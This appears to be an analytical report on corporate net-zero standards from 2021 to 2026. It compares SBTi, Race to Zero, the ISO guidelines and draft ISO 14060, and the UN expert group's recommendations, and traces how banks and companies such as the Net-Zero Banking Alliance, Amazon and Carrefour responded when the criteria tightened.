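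Race to Zero resembles PEFC, which endorses national forestry schemes and leaves them to apply their own rules. But PEFC's founders wanted an alternative to FSC, whereas Race to Zero promised at its launch to review its criteria every year. Oxford Net Zero explains that these reviews were meant partly to help climate initiatives converge on robust approaches.

In April 2021 Race to Zero (2021) distinguished more clearly between its "starting line" criteria, which every member must meet, and its optional "leadership practices". It then spent five months consulting more than 200 experts on a further revision. Firms that had to meet the criteria could take part in the consultation, but BankTrack, a group that campaigns on bank finance, reports that the peer review group combined the experts' recommendations and the Champions gave final approval.

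According to the Sierra Club (2022), an American environmental organization, Race to Zero's earlier criteria required members to commit to a fair share of the 50 percent cut in global carbon dioxide emissions needed by 2030. The campaign's *Starting Line and Leadership Practices 3.0* (2022) kept that commitment and added detail. Members had to publish a transition plan within 12 months of joining and align their lobbying, including trade association memberships, with the campaign's goals. They also had to recognize that net zero requires phasing out all unabated fossil fuels, those burned without capturing the carbon. The new criteria applied to new applicants from 15 June 2022 and to existing members a year later.

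These changes made the criteria stricter on paper, but in different ways. The lobbying rule widened their scope to a new subject. The fossil fuel clause made them more prescriptive, but the campaign regarded it as less of a change. Climate Action's summary describes the clause as "naming the implicit requirement" to phase out fossil fuels. A member that had taken the original criteria less literally might reasonably have seen it as a new obligation.

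How strict the criteria were in practice also depended on how peer reviewers interpreted them. The June 2022 version of Race to Zero's *Interpretation Guide* instructed members to restrict new fossil fuel projects and ruled out new coal projects, but the campaign later changed this wording. The guide was more lenient than the criteria on Scope 3. The criteria required targets to cover all greenhouse gas emissions, whereas the guide set the expected average at 90 percent, including Scope 3 emissions where they were material and the company had adequate data.

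The guide also let each partner define "fair share" if it could justify its method. In the guide's three examples, some initiatives required every member to halve its emissions by 2030, SBTi derived a company's share from climate scenarios for its industry, and C40, a network of large cities, allowed cities in poorer countries to cut more slowly than those in richer ones. Two similar companies could therefore make rather different promises by joining the campaign through different partners.

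### Two texts from the Egyptian climate summit

ISO and the UN's expert group launched their texts in November 2022 at COP27, the UN climate conference in Sharm el-Sheikh. ISO prepared its guidelines, IWA 42, through a workshop process meant for urgent needs, outside its usual committees. More than 1,200 experts from over 100 countries contributed, according to BSI (2024), which hosted the workshop.

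ISO's *Net Zero Guidelines* (2022) are for companies and for governments and voluntary initiatives that write rules for others. They contain recommendations, each marked by "should", and no requirements. The guidelines can last six years at most, after which ISO must withdraw them or convert them into another type of document. The draft ISO 14060 grew out of them.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed the 17 members of the expert group in March 2022. Catherine McKenna, a former Canadian environment minister, chaired it. The group, which had no power to examine companies, consulted more than 500 organizations in seven months before publishing ten recommendations. The United Nations announced that this completed the group's work.

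The UN High-Level Expert Group's *Integrity Matters* (2022) contains some of the firmest language of the four texts. For example, it recommends that companies stop exploring for new oil and gas fields. It also recommends that they press their trade associations to support climate action and plan what to do if the associations refuse, which could include leaving them.

### The four texts at the end of 2022

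The table lists the requirements for companies. For Race to Zero, it uses the June 2022 criteria, along with the guide's interpretation of what they require on Scope 3 and credits.

| | SBTi standard, Version 1.0 | Race to Zero criteria 3.0 | ISO guidelines | UN expert group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term target | Five to ten years after submission | Within the next decade, with a fair share of halving global CO₂ by 2030 | Every two to five years, with a fair share of halving global emissions by 2030 | Every five years, starting with 2025, in line with halving global emissions by 2030 |
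| Net-zero date | 2050 at the latest | 2050 at the latest, for all greenhouse gases | 2050 at the latest, for all greenhouse gases | In line with global net zero by 2050 for CO₂ and soon after for other gases |
| Scope 3 | Near term: two-thirds, if Scope 3 is at least 40 percent of the total. Long term: 90 percent | Included, with about 90 percent of all emissions covered where material and measurable | All relevant emissions, with reasons for any exclusion | The full value chain, with estimates or an explanation where data are missing |
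| Carbon credits | Do not count as cuts; permanent removals neutralize the remainder | No substitute for cuts; removal credits may neutralize the remainder | Do not count towards interim targets; only removals may balance the remainder | Do not count towards interim targets; only permanent removals may balance the remainder |
| Fossil fuels | Separate policy for fossil fuel companies | Phase down and out if unabated | Move away from them and phase out coal | No new supply; end coal power by 2030 in OECD countries and 2040 elsewhere |
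| Lobbying | No criterion | In line with net zero within 12 months of joining | Support climate policy and do not lobby against it | The same, with trade association memberships disclosed |
| Reporting | Yearly | Yearly, through platforms that feed a UN portal | At least yearly, in public | Yearly, through platforms that feed a UN portal |
| Who checks | SBTi | The partner initiative, which the peer review group has vetted | Any credible and competent third party | Independent third parties, none of them appointed by the group |
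| After a failure | SBTi refuses approval | Removal for persistent failure, under a mechanism still in development | The company takes corrective action | Voluntary initiatives should remove members that break their commitments |

The four agree on the main elements of a plan. A company should cut emissions in the next few years as well as by mid-century, start with its own emissions and those of its suppliers and customers, use removals only for emissions it cannot eliminate, and report publicly every year.

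These groups agree partly because they borrowed from one another. ISO took its net-zero date from Race to Zero and its examples of sector targets from SBTi. The expert group built on both SBTi and Race to Zero, and Race to Zero, in its guide, accepted SBTi's method for calculating a fair share. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence for the shared criteria than if they had reached the same conclusions separately.

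All the texts except SBTi's refer to halving global emissions by 2030, but they do not all define the cut in the same way. ISO measures it from 2018 and the expert group from 2020. A company that emitted 100,000 tonnes in 2018 and 80,000 in 2020, and applied the global figure to itself, could emit 50,000 tonnes in 2030 by ISO's measure but only 40,000 by the expert group's. Race to Zero's figure refers only to carbon dioxide, although its members' targets must cover all greenhouse gases.

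Target dates could also conflict. A single near-term target set seven years ahead would satisfy SBTi's rule but miss ISO's recommended interval, while one set three years ahead would fall within ISO's interval but break SBTi's rule. A company could satisfy both by setting a five-year target or several targets, so the conflict was more an inconvenience than a reason to seek an easier standard.

### A company that buys credits instead of cutting Scope 3

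The rules on Scope 3 gave companies more to gain from choosing a standard carefully. Suppose a manufacturer emits 100,000 tonnes a year, of which 35,000 are in Scope 3. It promises to halve its Scope 1 and 2 emissions by 2030, sets no target for Scope 3, and plans to buy 35,000 tonnes of credits every year. It would count its emissions as falling to 32,500 tonnes, a cut of 67.5 percent. If its Scope 3 emissions stayed the same, the actual total would be 67,500 tonnes, a cut of 32.5 percent.

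SBTi could still have approved the near-term target. Scope 3 makes up 35 percent of the company's emissions, which is below the 40 percent threshold, and SBTi would have disregarded the credits. It would have rejected a net-zero target, because the long-term part had to cover 90 percent of Scope 3. The company could still have advertised its approved near-term target, and customers unfamiliar with SBTi's rules might not have noticed that it lacked an approved net-zero target.

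The same plan should have failed under Race to Zero because its target covers only 65 percent of the company's emissions, not the 90 percent in the guide. But the company would have dealt with a partner initiative, and the outcome would have depended on whether that partner accepted poor data as an excuse.

The plan also departs from ISO's guidelines, which recommend including all relevant Scope 3 emissions and not using offsets to meet interim targets. The guidelines let a company leave out some Scope 3 emissions if it explains why, and no one has to approve the explanation. The expert group's recommendations rule out the plan more clearly, since they require Scope 3 targets and suggest using estimates where data are missing. However, the group had disbanded, so it would not have raised the matter with the company.

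A change in the company's circumstances could reverse some of these results. If Scope 3 emissions made up 45 percent of its total, SBTi would have required a near-term target for them too. A company with complete, approved targets could also pay a trade association to fight climate laws without violating any SBTi criterion, but it would fail the lobbying rules in each of the other texts.

### Why the checker matters more than the wording

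Only one organization examined companies' targets directly, and its rules allowed part of the manufacturer's plan. The stricter texts would have had less effect on a company that wanted to ignore them. Suppose eight companies in ten fall short of demanding guidance, but nobody examines them. All ten can claim to follow it. If three in ten fall short of a more lenient standard and a validator assesses them properly, those three must improve their plans or go without approval.

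SBTi validated targets under its own standard, so a company could not choose a more lenient validator for that standard. It could still choose the most convenient method that SBTi allowed, set only a near-term target, or not submit a target.

Under Race to Zero, a company could compare partners that all led to the same campaign. Its position was close to that of a forest firm choosing among FSC's certifiers, since outsiders may see only the campaign's name. A partner also has some reason to avoid expelling members, because a smaller initiative has less influence and may collect less in fees. The peer review group could limit such leniency by rejecting weak partners, but in June 2022 Race to Zero was still developing the procedure for removing members that persistently broke the rules. Companies could therefore shop for a lenient partner, though this doesn't establish whether any did.

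ISO's guidelines recommend that a credible and competent third party verify a company's progress, but they leave the choice of verifier open and create no system to license one. A consultant or auditor can turn the recommendations into its own scheme, as BSI did with its Net Zero Pathway, and must then decide which recommendations a client has to meet. Two such schemes could therefore differ considerably in stringency even if both are faithfully based on the guidelines.

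The expert group also let companies choose their verifier. It wanted a third party to verify the method behind every pledge, and it named SBTi, ISO and three financial-sector initiatives as examples, "among others". These organizations do different jobs, and ISO does not check companies at all. A company could therefore accept outside verification and still look for the most lenient verifier.

Net-zero criteria can influence companies even when no one checks compliance. Critics can use them to expose a company's omissions, much as campaigners compared the early forest schemes with FSC. Standard-setters can copy them, and governments can turn them into law. The expert group had these uses in mind when it asked voluntary initiatives to update their membership rules and regulators to adopt its recommendations. Such pressure takes time and works best on companies that outsiders already watch.

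### The expert group's diagnosis

The UN had set up the expert group in response to what its terms of reference call a "proliferation of criteria and benchmarks" of varying robustness, and a perceived lack of generally accepted standards for setting and judging pledges. The terms warn that this could undermine companies making a serious effort and allow others to announce targets without concrete plans or rely too heavily on offsets.

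The UN High-Level Expert Group put more weight on weak enforcement in its findings. Many voluntary initiatives had imperfect systems for tracking their members, and few had a clear way to remove those that failed. Companies often did not publish their progress, or published it in forms that outsiders could not compare. No international system existed for verifying net-zero pledges. The group also pointed out that two-thirds of the largest listed companies had no net-zero pledge, and only some of the rest had committed to an independent initiative.

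None of this is evidence of a race to the bottom. The group described criteria of uneven quality, which is consistent with sorting, but did not identify a standard-setter that had loosened its rules to win clients. The two texts with successive editions became stricter. Race to Zero added requirements in 2022, and SBTi's Version 1.1, published in April 2023, mostly clarified existing rules but turned one recommendation about recalculating targets into a requirement. A comparison over one or two years cannot rule out later loosening, especially since Race to Zero's existing members did not yet have to meet its new criteria.

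The group wanted different bodies to play different roles rather than merge their competing criteria into one. Voluntary initiatives such as SBTi would keep experimenting, Race to Zero would turn good practice into common norms, and ISO and other international bodies would write ground rules for wider use. Governments would then make the central requirements compulsory, beginning with large emitters. Regulation would also address the risk that companies doing little would take business from those doing more, a problem no voluntary standard could solve.

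The group asked voluntary initiatives to avoid conflicts of interest and asked governments to develop assurance standards for those who verify net-zero claims. It also called for an assessment of whether existing auditing standards were suitable for judging pledges. It did not say who should choose and pay the verifiers, two of the things the researchers in Gujarat had changed to get honest reports.

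## What banks and companies did when the criteria tightened, 2022 to 2025

Firms that dislike a stricter standard can look for an easier one, do without approval, or stay and press the standard-setter to relent. Between 2022 and 2025, more than a hundred banks faced this decision because of Race to Zero's new criteria, and several hundred companies faced it because SBTi had begun to enforce a deadline on those that had promised to set a target. There is little sign that many of these firms went to another organization to check their plans.

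### Race to Zero's rule on coal

Banks belonged to Race to Zero only indirectly, through the Net-Zero Banking Alliance (NZBA), which started with 43 members in April 2021. NZBA was one of seven alliances in the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero (GFANZ), an umbrella group for banks, insurers and investors, and GFANZ required its alliances to join Race to Zero. Race to Zero's peer reviewers approved NZBA's guidelines in 2021.

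The criteria of June 2022 put that approval in doubt because, under the reviewers' guide, they ruled out new coal projects. Capital Monitor pointed out that NZBA's commitment statement did not mention fossil fuels and that its guidelines only required banks to include them in their targets and plans. Energy Monitor (2022) reported figures submitted to a British parliamentary committee showing that only 60 of GFANZ's 240 largest members had any policy against supporting companies developing new coal projects, and that only 11 of those policies were robust.

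GFANZ's leaders welcomed Race to Zero's coal rule at first. Bloomberg, Carney and Schapiro quoted it in *Statement on "No New Coal"* and wrote that there was no rationale for financing new coal. The version GFANZ updated on 14 September 2022 still urges members to stop such financing but no longer quotes the rule.

That month, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Bank of America threatened to leave, according to unnamed people cited in American Banker's *Bankers told they can ignore binding fossil-finance restrictions*. S&P Global (2022), citing the Financial Times, reported that they did so because they feared legal challenges. Competition law restricts agreements between competitors, so if rival banks all promise not to finance coal mines, a prosecutor might call that a boycott. Republican politicians in the United States were already making such accusations. A bank that makes the same decision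 alone runs much less risk.

Race to Zero rewrote its guide in September. Linklaters' *GFANZ and UN Race to Zero announce transition plan guidance* (2022) quotes the new wording, which requires each member to "phase out" its support for new unabated fossil fuel assets, including coal, in line with scientific scenarios. Each member must decide its approach independently and comply with its legal obligations. Thomas Hale, co-chair of the peer review group, told Energy Monitor that the campaign had followed lawyers' advice and kept the substance closely aligned with the science.

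He had a point, since "phase out" is arguably stronger than the original instruction to "restrict" new fossil fuel assets. But a bank that financed a new coal plant would have broken an explicit rule in the June guide. Under the September guide, it could argue that some credible scenario allowed the plant. By the measures Judge-Lord and colleagues used for forest standards, the September guide still covered coal but was less prescriptive about it.

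The dispute continued after the wording changed. On 17 October (the date given by Leasing Life), Tracey McDermott, chair of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, wrote to its 119 members that Race to Zero could not impose requirements on the alliance or on individual banks. She said the alliance would consider the new criteria and decide for itself whether to change its guidelines.

Ten days later GFANZ dropped its requirement (Sierra Club, *Global Financial Alliance Must Ensure Credible Net-Zero Plans After Severing Ties*, 2022). Its alliances were now "encouraged, but not required" to partner with Race to Zero, according to a statement quoted by Euronews (2022). GFANZ said it needed flexibility because its members worked in highly regulated industries in 50 jurisdictions. In GFANZ's *2022 Progress Report* (2022), the alliances undertake only to "take note of" Race to Zero's advice.

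Competition law does not fully explain this decision, because Race to Zero had already removed the wording that worried the lawyers. Paddy McCully of Reclaim Finance, a campaign group, thought GFANZ was giving in to its Wall Street members. The alliances had gained the right to leave Race to Zero, but they were still partners that November.

If the press reports are right, a few banks threatened to leave, and that was enough to soften one rule and make the outside check on their alliance's rules optional. The banks had not looked for a more lenient campaign.

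### How the banks' alliance loosened its own rules

On 13 March 2024, NZBA's members voted to make its guidelines stricter by extending their targets to capital markets work, such as helping clients issue shares or bonds. UNEP FI (2024), the UN body that convened the alliance, noted that this work is some banks' largest source of attributable emissions. The change needed votes from more than half the members and the support of two-thirds of those voting, and it comfortably got both. Many banks were evidently willing to accept wider rules that they had written themselves, so the dispute of 2022 may have been partly about who set the rules.

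Membership of the Net Zero Banking Alliance had grown to over 140 banks by 2024. Goldman Sachs left that December, and the other big Wall Street banks followed within weeks (ESG Today, *Net Zero Banking Alliance Ceases Operations*, 2025). Canadian banks left soon afterwards. Republican politicians had warned financial firms that membership of climate alliances might be illegal, and had threatened to exclude them from state business.

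On 15 April 2025 the remaining members of the Net Zero Banking Alliance voted to loosen its rules. The table combines accounts from Global Trade Review's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals*, UNEP FI and ESG Today.

| | April 2021 | March 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting climate targets | Mandatory | Mandatory | Recommended |
| Temperature goal | 1.5°C | 1.5°C | Well below 2°C, striving for 1.5°C |
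| Capital markets work | Not covered | Mandatory | No longer mandatory |

In its announcement, the Net-Zero Banking Alliance described the vote as a renewal of its mandate. It said that many members now had to meet new legal reporting requirements and that banks in different markets needed more flexibility. Shargiil Bashir, then its chair, told Reuters that the new rules better reflected the slow pace of change in the real economy (Furness 2025, *Net Zero Banking Alliance drops 1.5 target*). He also said that 90 percent of members had supported the reforms and that he hoped more banks would join.

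A standard-setter lost members, made its main requirements optional, and hoped the change would attract new members, which comes close to a race to the bottom. The history of FSC and its rivals includes no equally clear case of a standard-setter weakening its written rules.

But the departing banks did not move to a rival alliance with easier rules. A separate group for asset managers, the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, also suspended its work in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock left. In October it stopped asking members to align their portfolios with net zero by 2050, according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025). GFANZ had already opened its work to firms outside any net-zero group, according to Insurance Journal's *Top Climate Group for Banks, Insurers, and Asset Managers Is Making Changes* (2025). Political pressure on all three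 organizations explains this pattern better than competition between standards.

Banks kept leaving NZBA even though it loosened its rules. Triodos, a Dutch bank that calls itself sustainable, announced its departure on the day of the vote and complained that the new guidelines were "watered down". HSBC left in July, followed by UBS and Barclays in August. Barclays said that, with most of the global banks gone, the alliance no longer had the membership to support the bank's transition. Each departure thus made membership less useful to the banks that stayed. Weaker rules also only partly helped banks that feared being accused of joining a climate cartel, since they would still belong to the alliance.

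The Net-Zero Banking Alliance (2025) opened a vote on 27 August on replacing its membership structure with a framework of guidance. Members agreed, and the alliance closed on 3 October (Insurance Journal, *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members*, 2025). According to ESG Dive (2025), the vote also gave a mandate to work out over the next six to twelve months how to continue the work. UNEP FI still publishes the target-setting guidance, but banks can choose how much of it to use.

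Gill Lofts of the accountancy firm EY argued that a framework would attract banks in emerging markets that had been unable to make the full commitment. This resembles Fischer and Lyon's model when an easier label does good by drawing in newcomers. The benefit depends on those banks setting targets and on the banks that left keeping theirs. Later that month, TPI Centre's *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds* (2025) reported that none of the banks it assessed had committed to end all activities dedicated to new oil and gas fields and new coal capacity, and that 61 percent had no policy to encourage high-emitting clients to change.

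The banks' alliance therefore lowered its standard in response to exits, and then lost more members anyway.

### Amazon looks for another validator

SBTi lets a company announce a commitment first and submit a target later. From January 2023 it gave companies 24 months to submit the target. It had previously deleted companies that missed the deadline from its public list, but now it kept them there with the label "commitment removed". Rives (2023) counted 121 such companies on 7 August, a week after a grace period ended.

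The label made one kind of failure public, whereas Farhi, Lerner and Tirole had found reasons for certifiers to keep rejections secret. But the label did not show which companies' targets SBTi had rejected. Verdantix, a research and advisory firm, argued that SBTi would be more credible if it explained why it rejected targets.

Amazon was the largest company on the list by market value. In 2019 it had promised to eliminate or offset all its emissions by 2040, and a year later it committed to submit its goals to SBTi. Its emissions had since risen by about 40 percent, despite a small fall in 2022, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon is removed from key list of climate-conscious companies*.

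Amazon blamed SBTi, arguing that its requirements and methods had changed since 2020 and that its way of measuring emissions did not suit Amazon's business. Smithfield Foods, a pork producer, blamed the forestry and agriculture rules that SBTi introduced in September 2022. Both explanations were convenient, but they had some basis. SBTi published its first net-zero standard only in October 2021, so a company that committed in 2020 did so without knowing what that standard would require.

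On 3 August Amazon wrote that it would keep working with SBTi while also seeking to set targets with "other organizations and credible third-party validators". Amazon was openly shopping for another standard, although it may have wanted a method that suited its business better rather than an easier one. When Trellis, an outlet that covers corporate sustainability, returned to the subject in 2025, it mentioned Amazon's removal and its climate pledge but no new validator. This suggests that Amazon left SBTi's process without replacing it.

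Amazon could still attract investors who cared about the environment after leaving the SBTi. At the time of its removal, it was among the three largest holdings of the world's largest exchange-traded fund marketed as environmentally and socially responsible. More than 900 such funds registered in the European Union also owned its shares. SBTi approval did matter to some investors, and the stock exchange operator Euronext had just launched indexes open only to companies with SBTi-approved targets.

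### The 239 companies that missed the deadline

In March 2024 SBTi revealed that it had removed the net-zero commitments of 239 companies, including Microsoft, Procter & Gamble, Unilever and Walmart. Signatories had told SBTi in a survey that the main obstacles were Scope 3, uncertainty about technology and doubts about whether a net-zero target was achievable.

By 2025 only 17 of the 239 companies had obtained SBTi's approval for a net-zero target, according to Trellis' *After their net-zero pledges expired, most companies set a course without SBTi*. Fourteen had obtained approval for a near-term target since the removals, and many others, including Microsoft and Walmart, already had one. At most 31 companies (13 percent) had gained a new approval of either kind, but many of the rest had never entirely left SBTi. Some may also have had a net-zero target under review, but SBTi does not comment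 on pending cases.

Trellis asked ten companies without an approved net-zero target what they were doing instead, and seven did not reply. The table combines the replies with what Trellis found in public statements.

| Company | Relationship with SBTi | Other approach |
|---|---|---|
| Carrefour | No net-zero target approved | ACT Initiative approved its interim targets |
| Unilever | Obtained approval for a near-term target after its removal | Aims for net zero by 2039 under a different definition; signed The Climate Pledge |
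| Microsoft | Already had an approved near-term target | Signed The Climate Pledge; is following SBTi's revision of its standard |
| Walmart | Already had an approved near-term target | Is following the revision |

Carrefour, a French retailer, comes closest to shopping for a lenient standard. The ACT Initiative, which the French government originally developed and the World Benchmarking Alliance now hosts, judged the interim targets in Carrefour's transition plan to be in line with 1.5°C. SBTi would probably reject Carrefour's net-zero commitment, because a review by the investor group Climate Action 100+ found that it does not cover Scope 3, which includes the emissions from producing the food Carrefour sells. But ACT approved only the interim targets, so its verdict does not show that it would accept a net-zero target without Scope 3. Carrefour has also begun to use ACT's method on its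 French suppliers, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted only ACT's approval.

The Climate Pledge, which Amazon co-founded, asks companies to reach net zero by 2040, ten years before SBTi's latest date, but is more lenient about how they get there. SBTi allows carbon removals only for the emissions left at the end, typically around 10 percent, while The Climate Pledge sets no upper limit and accepts a wider range of offsets. Under SBTi's rules, a company that emits a million tonnes a year would typically have to cut about 900,000 tonnes and remove carbon equal to the rest. Under the pledge it could, in principle, cut 300,000 tonnes and offset 700,000. It could then claim net zero ten years sooner while emitting seven times as much as under SBTi's rules, and poor offsets would not make up the difference.

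The pledge is not intended as a standard, so signing it does not give a company the outside approval that SBTi would have given. Trellis does not show that Microsoft, Procter & Gamble or Unilever signed it because of the removals. Unilever justified its plan by saying that it followed the definition of net zero used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, rather than SBTi's, but did not explain what difference this made.

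The main pattern was partial exit, which somewhat resembles option shopping. Companies such as Microsoft could keep SBTi approval for a near-term target while avoiding the stricter Scope 3 rule for net-zero targets.

The 239 are also a poor sample of SBTi's clients, because they exclude companies that met their deadlines. In 2025 SBTi told Trellis that net-zero submissions had more than doubled in 2024 and had grown by nearly 30 percent so far in 2025. SBTi had approved net-zero targets for more than 1,900 companies by then.

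SBTi took this growth as evidence that companies trusted it. The figures show that enforcing the deadline did not cause a mass exit from the scheme. But they count companies rather than emissions, and one large retailer or utility that stays away can emit more than many small firms that join. Together, the two trends suggest that willing companies submitted targets while reluctant ones kept whatever approval they already had.

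### The trustees' statement on carbon credits

On 9 April 2024, a month after SBTi announced the removals, its trustees issued a statement that seemed to offer such companies an easier route. They had decided to let companies use environmental attribute certificates, a category that includes carbon credits, to address Scope 3 emissions beyond the existing limits. The trustees described the certificates as an additional tool for tackling climate change, as long as their use followed evidence-based rules. Many SBTi staff objected publicly and called for the trustees to withdraw the statement. On 12 April SBTi clarified that its standards had not changed and that any new rule would have to go through its normal research, consultation and approval.

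Two facts are consistent with the suspicion that the trustees were accommodating clients. The proposal would have eased the obstacle that companies had named in SBTi's survey, and SBTi charges for validation, which Verdantix had criticized as a conflict of interest.

However, neither establishes the trustees' motive, and SBTi was not short of clients, since net-zero submissions more than doubled that year. The trustees may have believed that credits would bring money to useful projects while companies struggled to change their supply chains. The rules in force stayed the same, so the episode was at most an attempt to loosen them. Companies that wanted more freedom to use credits still had a reason to wait for the new version of the standard. Microsoft told Trellis that it was particularly interested in the rules on residual emissions and removals, and Unilever had already sent SBTi its comments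 on the draft.

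## The two net-zero standards of June 2026 compared

On 11 June 2026, SBTi published the version of its net-zero standard that Microsoft and Unilever had been waiting for. Six days later, ISO opened its consultation on ISO 14060, which turns its 2022 guidelines into requirements that a company can be checked against.

SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* (2026) is final and takes effect on 1 February 2027, whereas ISO 14060 was released as a draft for comment. ISO (2026) gave its national members twelve weeks, until early September, to settle their positions. Each country has one vote, and the international working group reviews the comments before finishing the text, so the requirements may change.

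SBTi has a large head start. More than 11,000 companies have targets it has validated, and the law firm Slaughter and May describes its standard as the general benchmark for a "credible" net-zero commitment. In a foreword to Version 2.0, SBTi's chair, Francesco Starace, calls ISO's standard complementary and suggests that it may appeal to companies just starting on net zero. By the logic of Fischer and Lyon's model, attracting those companies would do good unless ISO's standard was less demanding and also drew away companies that would otherwise have met SBTi's requirements.

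Whether ISO requires less depends on the company and the clause. The table lists the main provisions, based on ISO's own guide to the draft.

| | SBTi Version 2.0 | Draft ISO 14060 |
|---|---|---|
| Net-zero date | 2050 at the latest, for companies that set a net-zero target | Can be after 2050 in some countries |
| Long-term target | Optional, except with two of the three Scope 1 methods | Required for all scopes |
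| Near-term Scope 1 target | A straight line, an industry pathway or a plan to replace equipment | An emissions budget that runs until the net-zero date |
| Near-term Scope 3 target | Larger companies only, for categories that make up at least 5 percent of Scope 3, with exceptions | All companies, for emissions that pass a test of size and influence |
| Interval between targets | Five years | Five years at most for the first, then up to ten |
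| Carbon credits | Do not count towards targets | Do not count towards targets, but can help a company keep its claim after a miss |
| After a missed target | A new and steeper target, if the company made its best efforts | Up to three years to recover, twice at most |
| Who judges the plan | A body that SBTi has contracted | The company, a customer or an outside body |

### Which companies and emissions the targets cover

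SBTi divides companies into two categories. Large companies everywhere and medium-sized ones in high-income countries are in Category A and must set targets for all three scopes. Category B companies need targets only for Scopes 1 and 2. A company with 300 employees and a turnover of 60 million euros is in Category A if its ultimate parent is German and normally in Category B if the parent is Kenyan. SBTi applies the thresholds to the whole corporate group, so a multinational cannot avoid setting Scope 3 targets by submitting through a small subsidiary.

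ISO's draft has no such exemption. An annex suggests simpler methods for small firms, but a small firm seeking verification must still meet every requirement. SBTi's standard may therefore be the easier of the two for a small manufacturer with a long supply chain, contrary to what Starace's remark implies.

ISO's draft has four stages of claim. A company can claim a "net zero aspiration" once it has started the process and committed to setting targets, so a beginner can advertise an ISO claim before it has any target. The second claim requires targets and a transition plan, the third requires the company to be meeting its interim targets or taking remedial action, and the fourth requires it to have reached net zero. Customers may not notice the difference between an aspiration and a plan, although the wording of each claim does show which stage the company has reached.

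Fossil fuel producers may find ISO's standard more useful than SBTi's. Until SBTi finishes its methods for the sector, it will not validate targets for companies that extract coal, oil or gas, except some that get less than half their revenue from fossil fuels. ISO's guide mentions no similar exclusion, although the draft requires some targets for concrete activities, such as moving away from fossil fuels.

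The standards also select Scope 3 emissions differently. Suppose that half of an appliance maker's Scope 3 emissions come from materials, 35 percent from the electricity its appliances use, 8 percent from commuting and 7 percent from several small categories. SBTi lets it leave out commuting and any category below 5 percent, so its near-term target must cover 85 percent of Scope 3. SBTi's old standard required two-thirds.

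A new exception could reduce that 85 percent to 50. A company may ask to leave emissions from the use of its products out of its near-term target if it shows that it cannot reasonably apply any of SBTi's methods to them. It must then set a long-term target for those emissions, publish a plan with milestones and report on them every year. The appliance maker would probably not qualify, because one of the permitted methods is simply to sell a growing share of efficient products. SBTi has not yet published its procedure for granting exceptions, which will largely determine how many companies get one.

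ISO's test is based on how large the emissions are and how much influence the company has over them. The interim target must include emissions that meet both criteria, as well as those that meet one of them and a secondary criterion. The appliance maker would probably have to include materials and product use, since it chooses its suppliers and designs its products. ISO's long-term target must cover all of Scope 3, whereas SBTi requires no long-term Scope 3 target unless a company wants a net-zero target, so ISO's formal coverage is wider. SBTi's 5 percent rule is harder to dispute, since two examiners are more likely to disagree about a company's influence than about a share of emissions.

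### Option shopping under Version 2.0

SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0 Main Changes Document* (2026) lists "expanded target setting options" for every scope among the main changes. This gives firms more room for option shopping, although flexible options are not always lenient.

For Scope 1, a company can cut its emissions in a straight line to a small residual amount by 2050, follow a pathway for its industry, or schedule the replacement of its equipment. A steelmaker that emits 100,000 tonnes a year from one furnace and expects to reach a residual 10,000 tonnes would emit 1.32 million tonnes in total on a straight line from 2026 to 2050. If it instead kept emitting 100,000 tonnes a year until 2036 and then replaced the furnace, cutting emissions to 10,000 tonnes at once, it would emit 1.14 million. Replacing the furnace is better for the climate than the straight line if it happens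 before 2038.

A company using this method could promise a replacement and then put it off. SBTi requires companies using the method to publish a transition plan and set a long-term target, and those using the method's milestone version must later confirm that they have stopped investing in new equipment with unabated emissions. However, SBTi checks only that the transition plan exists and contains the required elements, not whether it is feasible.

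Companies have more room to choose the option that suits them for Scope 3. A company can cut its emissions directly, set separate targets for particular categories or materials, or increase the share of its direct suppliers and customers that are "in transition", which usually means they have their own near-term science-based targets. It can measure that share by emissions or by money.

The choice of measure can matter a great deal. Suppose a manufacturer spends 60 million euros a year on advertising and software, which cause 5,000 tonnes of emissions, and 40 million on steel, which causes 95,000. If the advertising and software firms have targets and the steel supplier does not, suppliers in transition account for 60 percent of the manufacturer's spending but only 5 percent of its supplier emissions. The manufacturer could report substantial progress by spending without reducing emissions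 from steel, their main source.

SBTi has some protection against this. Larger companies must identify emissions-intensive activities in their value chain, such as steelmaking, and plan how to decarbonize any that make up at least 5 percent of Scope 3. At the end of the five years, they must report how much of each activity meets SBTi's benchmark. The manufacturer would therefore have to reveal how little of its steel was low-carbon, even if it had met its supplier target. NewClimate Institute considers these supplier and customer targets loosely defined and knows of little evidence that they work. It prefers targets for particular activities and recommends including them in SBTi's forthcoming standards for individual industries.

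Version 2.0 also requires separate targets for Scope 1 and Scope 2. The old version allows a combined target, which SBTi advertises as one of its flexibilities. A company with 20,000 tonnes in Scope 1 and 80,000 in Scope 2 could meet a combined target of 42 percent just by buying clean electricity, without reducing its Scope 1 emissions.

The new rules on certificates partly settle the argument that SBTi's trustees started in 2024. A company must first do what it feasibly can in its own operations and supply chain. It may then support cleaner production in a system it shares with others, such as an electricity grid or a group of suppliers. If outside constraints rule that out too, it may support the same kind of activity elsewhere in its sector, for example by buying certificates for low-carbon steel from a mill that does not supply it. High cost alone does not justify moving from one step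 to the next. These actions can count towards progress, but the company must report them separately and cannot claim them as cuts in its own emissions. Carbon credits still cannot replace those cuts.

### An emissions budget and a late start

For Scope 1, ISO's draft limits a company's total emissions between its base year and its net-zero date. Carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere, so two companies that reach net zero in the same year can have done very different amounts of damage before then. ISO derives its pathways from a global budget of around 600 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020.

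Suppose a company emitted 100,000 tonnes in 2020 and has a budget of 14.4 times that, or 1.44 million tonnes, until 2050. The real multiple would depend on the company's industry and country, but 14.4 is a plausible average, since the world emits roughly 42 billion tonnes a year and 600 billion tonnes would last about 14.4 years at that rate. The table assumes that the company's emissions fall steadily to a residual 10,000 tonnes a year.

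| What the company does | Yearly cut, as a share of 2020 emissions | Total emissions, 2020 to 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Starts in 2020, reaches the residual level in 2041 and stays there | 4.2% | 1.26 million tonnes |
| Starts in 2020 and follows a straight line to 2050 | 3% | 1.65 million tonnes |
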